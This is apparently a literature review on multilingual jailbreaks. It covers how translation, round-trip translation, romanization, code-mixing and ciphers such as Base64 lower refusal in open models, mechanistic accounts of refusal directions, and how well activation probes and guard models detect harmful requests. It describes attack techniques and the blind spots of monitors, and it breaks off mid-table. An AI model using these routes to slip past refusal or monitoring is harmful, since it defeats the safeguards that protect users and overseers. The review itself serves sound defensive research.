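Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B on several rewritten versions of the same requests. They paired each of 385 harmful instructions from AdvBench with a harmless version of similar length and structure, then produced four versions of every instruction in each of 18 languages, for a total of 55,440 prompts. The first was a plain translation. The second, often called translationese, was translated into the language, back into English and into the language again. The third rewrote the translation in another script, usually the Latin alphabet, and the fourth mixed English with the other language.

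| Version | Overall pattern | Share of harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | Much higher in languages with less training data | Llama: about 8% in the highest-resource tier, nearly 80% in the lowest |
| Round-trip translation | Similar, but higher than plain translation in languages with a moderate amount of data | Korean on Aya: 51%, against 14% for plain translation |
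| Changed script | Very high for many languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet | Hindi on Llama: 99%, against 15% for plain translation |
| Mixed languages | Less dependent on the amount of training data | Zulu on Llama: 85%, against 97% for plain translation |

The comparison holds the intended meaning constant, so it shows that the form of a request can matter as much as its language. The matched harmless versions are harder to distinguish from the harmful requests than everyday Alpaca tasks are, although each pair still differs in the words that make the request harmful.

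Ifebi and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but they counted any coherent reply as a success unless WildGuard classified it as a refusal. They judged coherence by a reply's language, characters and length, so a fluent reply on the wrong subject would pass. The figure of 99% for romanized Hindi could therefore include many replies from a model that had misread the request. People checked a sample of WildGuard's judgments and agreed with all of them, but that would confirm only that the replies were not refusals. The researchers also generated replies to the harmless versions of the requests. Checking whether those replies addressed the question would have shown how often the models misread harmless romanized text.

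Mixed-language requests have a similar problem. If a model can't understand the foreign words, it may answer only the English part of the request, which would count as a successful attack even if the answer was harmless.

Some of the figures for changed scripts are hard to believe. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanizing it should change little beyond accents and special letters. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of harmful requests in ordinary Yoruba and 0% in romanized Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues also report that Qwen's rate was 38 points lower for romanized Yoruba than for English, and 48 points lower for romanized Russian. The first comparison implies an English rate of 38%, but the second implies at least 48%. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong or the comparisons used different baselines.

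### Harm too weak to trigger refusal, and harm lost earlier

Ifebi and colleagues propose two ways in which a model can fail to refuse. In the first, which they call subthreshold activation, the model represents the harm but the representation adds too little to the refusal direction. They treat refusal as a threshold decision, with h for the activation at the last post-instruction token and r for a refusal direction computed from English requests:

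refuse if r · h > τ

In the second, semantic recovery failure, the model never forms a representation of harm from the text that could trigger a refusal.

The evidence for the first failure comes from probes that Ifebi and colleagues trained separately in each language. In all but the lowest-resource tier, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85, even though the harmless examples were matched versions of the harmful ones. These results include Swahili, in which Qwen failed to refuse 96% of plainly translated harmful requests. Balani and Panda's poor results in Swahili may therefore partly reflect an English direction that doesn't fit the language. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in late layers, which Ifebi and colleagues interpret as the second failure. Poor translation could have the same effect if it garbled the few words that distinguished the harmful requests from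 the harmless ones.

*Minionese* extends this account to the other versions of the requests, attributing the results for changed scripts to the model losing track of the harm early. For mixed-language requests, it suggests a third mechanism, in which the mixture disrupts how the model identifies the language. However, its layer-by-layer results are for plain translation. The paper describes its evidence as correlational and leaves a direct test of the mixed-language explanation to future work. It therefore provides good evidence that refusal changes for romanized and mixed-language requests, but little evidence about whether models recognize the harm in them.

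The threshold is another weak point because Ifebi and colleagues set τ to 0.95 without explaining the value or showing that it separates refused requests from answered ones in English. Activations also differ in scale between models. Along the paper's main refusal direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless English requests was 9.7 on Qwen, 6.1 on Aya and 2.8 on Llama. A threshold of 0.95 is about a tenth of the gap on Qwen and a third of it on Llama, so "subthreshold" means different things in the two models. A better method would fit a threshold to English refusals for each model and layer, then test whether it predicts refusals in other languages.

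They also found that the harmfulness directions for English and other languages were 40 to 65 degrees apart in the highest-resource tier and 85 to 90 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular, in the lowest. But a probe fitted to a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions is noisy, and two noisy probes can point in very different directions even when they detect the same property. Measuring the angle between two English probes, each trained on half of the data, would show how much of the difference is noise.

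By the paper's own classification of failures, recognition of harm was usually weaker than normal when refusal failed. The classification had three categories: a weak harm signal, a strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal, and both signals weak. Most cases fell into the third category, a few of the lowest-resource cases fell into the first, and none fell into the second. This gives little support to the idea that models fully recognize harm and then ignore it. However, any problem with the threshold would also affect the classification, so it can't rule out stronger recognition.

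Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a stronger refusal signal on Qwen (correlation 0.53), but a weaker one on Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). If a weak harm signal limits refusal, the correlation should be positive on all three models. Either these measurements don't capture the signals they are meant to, or something other than the strength of the harm signal determines how much of it reaches refusal in Aya and Llama.

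## Why does recognition sometimes fail to produce refusal?

The model may represent the harm in a request, but too weakly to set off a refusal, as Ifebi and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues both suggest.

### A threshold that suits English

To see how much a lower score can matter, suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that the model refuses any request scoring above 2.

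| | English | Another language | The same language, threshold at −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless requests | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Average score, harmful requests | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 31% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | Under 0.01% | 4% |

A probe separates harmful from harmless requests almost as well in the second language as in English, yet the model refuses less than a third of harmful requests in the second language. Setting the refusal threshold at −0.25, halfway between that language's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, would raise the refusal rate to 96%. Adding 2.25 to every score would have the same effect, but in English it would make the model refuse 60% of harmless requests, so the same correction wouldn't work for both languages.

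A refusal rate of 31% could also arise if only the scores of harmful requests fell, to 1.5, while those of harmless requests stayed at 0. The AUROC would then be 0.86, and no threshold would work well. A threshold at the midpoint, 0.75, would refuse 77% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones. The published results may lie between this case and a general shift. Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.85 in most languages, and they emphasize the drop in the scores of harmful requests.

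Refusals of harmless requests were more common in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones on all three models, rising from 0.9% to 13.5% on Qwen. This also doesn't fit a uniform shift, because if every harmfulness score had fallen, these refusals should have almost disappeared. Some of them may have been statements that the model couldn't answer in that language, which the judge's instructions allowed it to count as refusals. Even so, a low harmfulness score can't explain them.

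### Removing and adding the direction

To test whether their harmfulness direction affects refusal, Aziz and colleagues removed it at one layer at a time, from both the request and the reply as the model wrote it. They used harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages. Removing the direction at the most effective middle layer reduced refusal to nearly zero on Qwen and below 15% on Gemma and Llama. Refusal stayed much higher when they removed it at layers outside the middle band.

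Ablation is a crude test, though, because it sets the score to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. In the example above, harmless requests average zero in English but minus two in the other language. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, found that ablation alone made some models incoherent, and that combining it with an added vector gave more precise control over refusal. A fall in refusal after ablation may therefore partly reflect damage to the model.

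In the second test, Aziz and colleagues added increasing multiples of the direction to harmful requests. On Qwen, requests in low-resource languages reached their highest refusal rate at a larger multiple than requests in high-resource languages. The threshold account predicts this, since requests that start further below the threshold need a larger addition to reach it.

Other explanations also predict this result. A request would also start far from refusal and need a larger push if the model had missed its harm completely, or if the model had represented the harm normally but passed it on weakly to later layers. The result therefore doesn't show that a weak signal normally prevents refusal.

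A more specific test would replace only the component of a harmful Khmer request's activation along the direction with the component from its English original. If the model then refused Khmer requests as often as English ones, the low score would be enough to explain the gap. Aziz and colleagues' repair raised scores towards the range for high-resource languages, but Qwen still failed to refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that the score is only part of the problem.

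Results were similarly mixed in a larger model. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during harmful requests in three languages. Compliance fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless requests also formed much weaker clusters in Bashkir and Tajik (silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07) than in Belarusian (0.17) or English (0.36).

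Some of the signal that appears lost could be at a different layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was perpendicular to the English one. Bashkir aligned best with English at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at about layers 20 to 25. A study that reads or steers every language at the same layer might therefore miss a signal that is present at another layer. Translation errors could also weaken the clusters. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not native knowledge of the three languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

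### From harm to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Even a strong harm signal might not lead to refusal if later steps fail. Kompella and Mahajan argue this in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a study of Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models may differ from ordinary chat models in how recognition leads to refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models and found that ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance less reliably than in chat models, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

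Sarvam-30B is also a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP at a given layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs at a layer, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring few, and the model combines their outputs (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*). Sarvam-30B has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first have 128 experts, and the router picks six of them for each token.

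Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful requests with matched harmless versions, in English and five Indian languages. Their main measurements differ sharply between the middle and the end of the network.

| Measurement | Layer 11 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a probe could identify the language (chance is 17%) | 40% | 96% |
| Size of the difference in activations between refusing and complying | 13.7 | 81.7 |
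| Overlap between English and Indian languages in harm-related experts (chance is 0.04) | 0.43 | 0.03 |

Sarvam-30B seems to register harm in its middle layers, where activations carry the least information about language. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages, taken from the request, had an average cosine of 0.90. The gap between harmful and harmless requests was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. By the measure that Oppong and colleagues used for African languages, the Indian languages retain about 53% to 60% of the English difference, far more than any of the African languages did. But Sarvam-30B was built for these Indian languages, so it may represent harm in them unusually well.

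Kompella and Mahajan compared refusals with compliant replies. Refusals scored higher along the harmfulness direction, with the largest gap, 0.95 standard deviations, at layer 9. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. The AUROC would be 1.0 if a strict threshold on this score decided whether the model refused, so something else must decide many cases.

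The larger difference between refusing and complying appeared in late layers, in a direction almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. This alone is weak evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, because one direction came from the request and the other from the reply.

Steering is better evidence of how recognition and refusal are connected. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass through the network, the probability of a refusal word rose at that layer, but the effect faded out by layer 18. When they added the direction again for every token the model wrote, it refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, along with 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm signal can therefore cause refusal,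 but in this model its influence seems to build up as the model writes.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Steering made the model refuse 93% of the harmful requests at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the decision whether to refuse is settled at about layer 11 or 12. The percentages are rough, since steering at layer 10 produced 80% refusal in this comparison but 65% in the first experiment.

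To find what produces the late change, the researchers estimated each component's contribution to the refusal word by multiplying its activation by a gradient. Almost all of the net effect came from the last layer, layer 18, where the expert networks raised the refusal word's score by 9.5 and attention lowered it by 8.9. When the researchers halved the attention output at that layer, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and its fluency hardly changed. Attention at the last layer therefore seems to suppress refusal. But reducing the output to a quarter made the model refuse only 37%, possibly because this damaged its fluency much more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also identifies attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, so the pattern may not be unique to Sarvam-30B.

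### Where the languages diverge

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that refusal fails in some languages because the model's later processing differs by language. For each language and layer, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18.

Late divergence isn't specific to refusal. Bandarkar and colleagues found it with ordinary translated text in several mixture-of-experts models, which used similar experts across languages in the middle layers and different ones near the beginning and end. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern. The divergence could occur without any failure of safety, because a model has to produce words in a particular language at the end. In Sarvam-30B, however, experts associated with the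 harm category still overlapped at about three times the chance level at layer 18, which points to a more specific explanation.

The overlap may also be low because no experts at layer 18 track harm closely. In that case, the ten highest correlations in each language would be mostly noise, and the lists would overlap no more than expected by chance. Kompella and Mahajan call their explanation only a "candidate mechanism" and didn't test it by changing which experts the model used. They also averaged the contributions of attention and experts over refused requests, so their results don't show whether attention holds back refusal more strongly in Hindi than in English.

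The researchers repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model that answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Here too, experts in a late layer promoted refusal and attention opposed it by an equal amount, and the overlap in harm-related experts peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance at the end. Strengthening the late experts raised refusal to at most 59% before the output broke down. But the researchers describe the perpendicular directions and the efficient, effective change to attention as model-specific. They also ran the second model without a reasoning trace, so this test can't confirm that refusal builds up during writing.

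### Telling the explanations apart

These studies support three explanations for an answered harmful request, and each predicts a different observation.

| Explanation | What happens inside the model | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted score | The usual harm signal is present, but scores are too low to reach the threshold | At equal scores, the model refuses equally often in both languages |
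| Weak link | The harm signal is strong enough, but later steps don't turn it into a refusal | At equal scores, the model refuses less often in the second language |
| Harm never represented | The model doesn't extract the harmful meaning | No probe trained in that language separates matched requests at any layer, and the model can't say what the user wants |

Several of these groups already have data that should allow them to compare requests with equal scores. For example, they could compare refusal rates between harmful English and Khmer requests that score between 3 and 4. The scores would need to come from before the model settles on refusal, preferably from the last token of the user's text, because scores from the post-instruction tokens may partly measure refusal itself.

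Some existing data show a general shift in scores. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili requests on Llama had negative raw scores along the English direction, although harmful requests still scored clearly above safe ones. This gap was only 27% as large as in English. In the other languages and models they tested, so little of the gap remained that moving a threshold along the English direction could hardly restore reliable refusal.

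Sarvam-30B provides the best evidence for a weak link between recognition and refusal, but its harm signal was also weaker in the Indian languages than in English, so both a weak link and a weaker harm signal may contribute. Ifebi and colleagues found no case of a strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal in their three models. To the extent that their threshold is meaningful, this is evidence against a weak link acting alone in those models.

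The third explanation is most plausible for small models and languages they barely understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested comprehension of requests in lower-resource languages. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the harmful goal in less than half of the requests, while the groups of larger and closed models identified it in 60.1% to 94.7%. Missing the meaning should therefore cause fewer failures in the larger models, but this result is not evidence about the other two kinds of failure.

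### Does safety training tie refusal to English?

None of the three explanations accounts for why a signal that produces refusal in plain English would fail to do so in translated or encoded requests. One hypothesis is that models learn about harm from text in many languages and forms, but learn to refuse mostly from plain English examples. Refusal would then depend on features that are weaker in translated or encoded harmful requests than in plain English ones. Reblitz-Richardson found that moral directions form before safety training and the refusal direction forms mostly after it, which makes it plausible that models learn about harm before they learn to refuse.

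Ivanova's ablation results fit the hypothesis. Removing the English direction raised compliance with Bashkir requests from 88% to 98%, eliminating about four fifths of the refusals. Removing the direction computed from Bashkir lowered compliance to 72%. The few refusals in Bashkir seem to depend more on the English direction than on the difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir requests.

Sarvam-30B also seems to use English when it decides whether to refuse. Even when it replied in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in its written reasoning were basic Latin. Words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" were readable from its activations by layer 9. But the use of English can't by itself explain the gap in refusal rates between languages, because a model that converted every request into English well enough should refuse equally often in all of them.

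Training experiments test the hypothesis more directly. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse using examples in English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in ten languages. After training with each of six standard methods, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to at most 2% of English requests but to 44% to 57% of Swahili ones. Before training, the Swahili figure was 56%.

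Yang and colleagues then trained a small classifier on a middle layer, where requests group more by meaning than by language, and trained the model to use the classifier's output when replying. Harmful answers in Swahili fell to 13%, again without Swahili training examples. This suggests that the model had usable information about harm in Swahili that the standard methods hadn't connected to refusal. Comprehension still mattered, because the classifier was more accurate in Swahili on Qwen2.5 models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili.

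Refusal training does carry over to some languages it doesn't include. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same six methods reduced harmful answers in Thai, also absent from the training data, from 17% to 3% or less. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the model and the test. When models were trained only on high-resource languages, attacks in translated versions of AdvBench succeeded 1.16% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and 5.88% on Qwen3-8B. On another multilingual test, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 23.39% of the time.

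The strongest evidence that refusal learned in English carries over to other languages comes from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to refuse in a single language. Training in English gave the lowest attack success across languages, while training in Latvian or Lithuanian gave the highest. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that multilingual safety training helped languages outside the training set nearly as much as those in it. A better hypothesis than a strict tie to English is that training attaches refusal to features that English activates most reliably and that other languages share to the extent that the model understands them.

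Attack success rates can't show whether training changed the harm signal or its connection to refusal. Researchers could find out by training copies of one pretrained model to refuse in different languages and comparing their harmfulness scores before and after that training. These training experiments also vary the language of a request but not its encoding, so they offer little support for the part of the hypothesis about plain text. Researchers could test that part directly by measuring whether He and colleagues' cipher-trained models refuse enciphered harmful requests.

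## Can the internal signal be used to detect harmful requests?

If a model's activations indicate harm in a request that it doesn't refuse, a separate monitoring program could use that signal to block the reply, alert a person or start a slower check. The monitor would need little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations. It would be most valuable for harmful requests that models seldom refuse, including many translated ones. To be useful, it has to catch harmful requests that the model would have answered, without flagging too many harmless ones.

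### Latent Guard

Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, flags a request if the model's activation at the last token of the user's text is closer, on average across all layers, to the average for 100 harmful requests than to the average for 100 harmless ones.

They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often each detector was right about requests that the chat model had handled wrongly. The first four rows cover harmful requests that the chat model answered.

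| Requests | Llama 2: Latent Guard | Llama 2: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 93.9% | 45.5% | 59.3% | 37.3% | 54.6% | 59.4% |
| Harmful, adversarial suffix | 100% | 100% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Harmful, persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 0% | 65.0% | 6.8% | 75.0% | 17.8% |
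| Harmful, jailbreak template | 100% | 76.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% | 84.4% | 78.5% | 50.0% | 91.6% | 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. The largest loss was on jailbreak templates with Qwen2.

However, each detector used its own threshold, and any detector can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall. The harmless requests in this comparison were all alarming-sounding XSTest questions, so a detector that flagged every request in a jailbreak template, harmful or not, would have scored perfectly on the template row without lowering its other scores.

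### Monitors compared with refusal

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) removed this advantage in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* by holding false alarms constant. They treated refusal as a detector, counting each harmless prompt the model refused as a false alarm, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

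Fifteen open models of up to 32 billion parameters were tested on English prompts with misleading wording. The 1,712 harmful prompts used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The 536 harmless ones used similar jailbreak tactics or contained alarming words. The typical model refused about 4.5% of the harmless prompts.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught, median |
|---|---|
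| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the user's text | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier, no activations | 24% |
| Linear probe, last token of the user's text | 32% |
| Classifier using a separate text encoder | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 44% |

In its original form, Latent Guard caught clearly fewer harmful prompts than refusal did in 13 of the 15 models, and clearly more in none. Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in all 15. At its published threshold, Latent Guard was also poor at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts written with the same jailbreak tactics. The share of harmful prompts it missed plus the share of harmless prompts it flagged was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model, compared with 0.50 for Llama Guard 3 and 1 for random guessing. Latent Guard's perfect scores on jailbreak templates may therefore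 partly reflect a tendency to flag such templates whether or not the request is harmful.

Moving Latent Guard to the last template token raised its catch rate to 44%, but that is the position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal most visible. To check what the monitor detected there, Mishra and colleagues used prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed, so that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. They computed

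Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If the two monitors scored each prompt identically, the two probabilities would add up to 1 and Π would be zero, because every prompt that A refused is one that B answered. If each monitor followed its own model's decisions, both probabilities would be above 0.5 and Π would be positive. On a separate set of prompts, Π was 0.04 at the last token of the user's text and 0.23 at the last template token. Π was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply began with a typical refusal word.

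This supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two positions, but it undermines the case for using the signal as a monitor. The score that was largely independent of refusal caught fewer harmful prompts than refusal did, and the score that caught more was mostly a finer measure of the model's inclination to refuse. That second score can detect a near-refusal, but it will usually miss a request the model is fully willing to answer. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 combinations of method, training data and token position, and every one that clearly outperformed refusal on the full set of prompts tracked the model's decisions about whether to refuse.

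Some of the extra harmful requests that the signal caught were also ones the models had refused. The researchers missed these refusals because they identified refusals by stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all of which this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses (2026)* offers a reason why separate guard models may have a similar blind spot. Models and monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same indirect requests. Steering one guard model along a direction for explicitness changed its verdicts. An encoded request has no explicit wording on its surface, so a guard that can't decode it would lack this cue.

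### What this implies for translated requests

The prompts in these comparisons were in English, where refusal is a strong baseline. Refusal caught 65% of the harmful prompts with slang, misspellings and similar changes, and most monitors that read the last token of the user's text caught fewer. But refusal caught only 5% of the persuasive prompts. Most activation monitors caught more of these, and those reading the last token of the user's text caught up to 26%. Monitors seem to help most where refusal is weakest, and refusal is weak in many low-resource languages.

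Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 28.8% of harmful requests and 13.5% of harmless ones in low-resource languages. For a rough estimate of how much a probe might help, suppose that it flags the same 13.5% of harmless requests and that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.85, the probe would catch about 64% of harmful requests, more than twice the share that the model refused. With an AUROC of 0.79, which Balani and Panda found for Swahili and Telugu when they used hard negatives, it would catch about 52%. With their Amharic figure of 0.56, it would catch 19%.

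These refusal rates and AUROCs come from different requests, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that Mishra and colleagues' negative result may not extend to languages in which the model represents harm but rarely refuses.

### A monitor for 73 languages and encodings

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a monitor specifically for translated and encoded prompts. They began by looking for the layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct where a sentence and its translation are most alike. For English sentences eᵢ and their translations lᵢ, they computed

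U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

The first term compares each sentence with its own translation, and the second compares it with translations of other sentences. Subtracting the second prevents a layer from scoring well just because all its activations are similar. U was highest at layer 57 of 81. It was much lower for encodings than for natural languages, which suggests that the model often failed to represent what the encoded sentences meant.

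They then trained a small neural network on activations from that layer, averaged over the tokens in a prompt. The training data were 2,800 English examples, half harmful, and their translations. The translations covered 53 natural languages and 20 encodings, including Base64 and ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, but they trained the network on only half of these 73. Average accuracy was 86.2% for natural languages and 73.1% for encodings. On those left out of training, it was 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model they had fine-tuned on the same training languages.

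These accuracies are weak evidence about false alarms. In the tests on translated English benchmarks, one of the comparison classifiers scored almost zero on five of the seven and about 50% on the other two. A classifier that flags almost nothing would get those scores if the five contained only harmful prompts and the two were evenly mixed. Accuracy on the five is then the share of prompts flagged, and OMNIGUARD's was between 87% and 90%. On the two mixed benchmarks, OMNIGUARD scored 76.7% and 75.1%, and the standard version of PolyGuard scored slightly higher, at 78.3% and 76.5%. OMNIGUARD's overall lead therefore came from benchmarks that don't test for false alarms.

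The monitor tended to be more accurate in languages where Llama was better at judging whether a text was positive or negative, a simple test of comprehension. But it sometimes did fairly well even where Llama scored little better than chance on that test. The test may have underestimated what Llama understood, or the monitor may have relied on cues that require no understanding. On benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, a monitor that tended to flag unfamiliar text would also appear accurate.

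Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand the input. Their image experiments may include an example. A version built on Molmo-7B, a model that reads both text and images, caught nearly all harmful prompts hidden in images by four methods, including rotating and mirroring the text, but only 0.4% of those written in Base64. A version of Llama Guard 3 for images caught 98.8% of the same Base64 prompts, so a separate guard can cover a case that an internal monitor misses. Llama Guard might also flag harmless Base64 images, which the catch rate doesn't measure.

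### Cost and delay

The strongest argument for activation monitors is cost. A separate guard has to process the text again, often with billions of parameters, whereas a probe adds a small calculation to work that the main model is already doing. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, express the difference in delay as

with separate guards: T_prompt filter + T_model + T_reply filter + 2 × T_network

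with a probe: the longer of T_model and T_probe

The probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the model's total. It ran in less than a millisecond, while generating a reply typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The formula for separate guards assumes that each step waits for the previous one to finish. A service could instead run the prompt filter alongside the main model, which would reduce the delay but not the amount of computation.

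Probes were also much faster in other measurements. Llorente-Saguer found that a probe added about 4 milliseconds when it shared the main model's computation, while three separate guards took 50 to 90 milliseconds. Verma and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds for OMNIGUARD on a set of harmful prompts in five languages and encodings, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard and 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. The OMNIGUARD time excludes the main model's processing of the prompts, which a service would need with or without a monitor.

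There is stronger evidence that a probe uses less compute than a guard model than that it is as accurate. Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items flagged. Their probe scored 83.5% on one benchmark and 82.7% on another, while WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.9% and 84.4%. They took the guards' scores from other papers, and they had trained their probe on examples from the same datasets used in the benchmarks, which would put a guard without that training at a disadvantage.

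### Probes in production

AI developers have designed probes for their own products. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ monitors several layers of the model at once, and Khatri et al. report that it performs as well as separate classifiers with a fortieth of the computation. Google DeepMind has developed probes for its Gemini models. He et al., some of whom work at Anthropic, tested probe designs from both companies on open models and tried to reduce the probes' false alarms.

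Streaming probes score a conversation token by token as the model writes. Anthropic's design uses a linear probe to score each token and averages the latest 16 scores. Training puts most weight on the highest-scoring stretches, so a few technical terms can dominate the result. He et al. found that such probes flagged harmless biology questions because the questions contained terms that also appear in dangerous ones.

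They instead trained the probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, so that an isolated spike would count for less. They also penalized uneven scores in harmless conversations. With false alarms held at 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful conversations than strong streaming probes did. This is a relative gain, for example from 60% to about 81%.

A streaming probe might be especially useful for encoded requests, because it could detect harm that the model decodes only while writing its reply. The probes tested by He and colleagues remained accurate on ciphers in open models that the researchers had trained to read them. This doesn't establish how well a production system handles translated requests or encodings that its model reads poorly.

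### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it includes thresholds that would flag too many harmless requests to be practical. Llorente-Saguer therefore also reported the share of harmful prompts each detector caught when it flagged 1% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma, a guard model with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at that threshold.

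Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a service receives 100,000 requests. There will be 100 harmful requests and 99,900 harmless ones, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces 999 false alarms. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

share = (p × catch rate) / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

where p is the proportion of all requests that are harmful, here 0.001. The table applies this to Llorente-Saguer's results.

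| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30 | 999 | 3.0% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 58 | 999 | 5.5% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe | 0.982 | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93 | 999 | 8.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | Nearly 100 | 999 | 9.1% |

Even a detector that caught every harmful request would raise about ten false alarms for each correct flag, so a service that blocked every flagged request would mostly block harmless ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

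The catch rates also depend heavily on the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. In Llorente-Saguer's test, a third of these harmless prompts were alarming-sounding XSTest questions. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the threshold was set using only everyday Alpaca instructions, but 15% to 31% when it was set using only XSTest, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Both comparisons used plainly written English prompts.

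False-alarm rates vary even among ordinary tasks. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics (2026)* tested a monitor that follows activations from layer to layer. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it wrongly flagged an average of 1.2% of prompts across seven harmless benchmarks. It flagged none of the coding or mathematics problems but 5.3% of the Alpaca instructions. In the example above, the average rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms, and the Alpaca rate about 5,300.

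A service could use a probe that takes little compute to decide which requests to send to a slower guard. If that guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 10 of the 999 false alarms would remain. But both may react to the same alarming words, so more would probably remain.

### Unequal errors between languages

As with refusal, a threshold that suits English can cause very different errors in other languages. Suppose that English scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, that harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones 4, and that the threshold wrongly flags 1% of harmless English requests. The table shows the errors the same threshold would cause in two other languages, one where all scores are one point lower and one where they are one point higher.

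| | English | Scores one point lower | Scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
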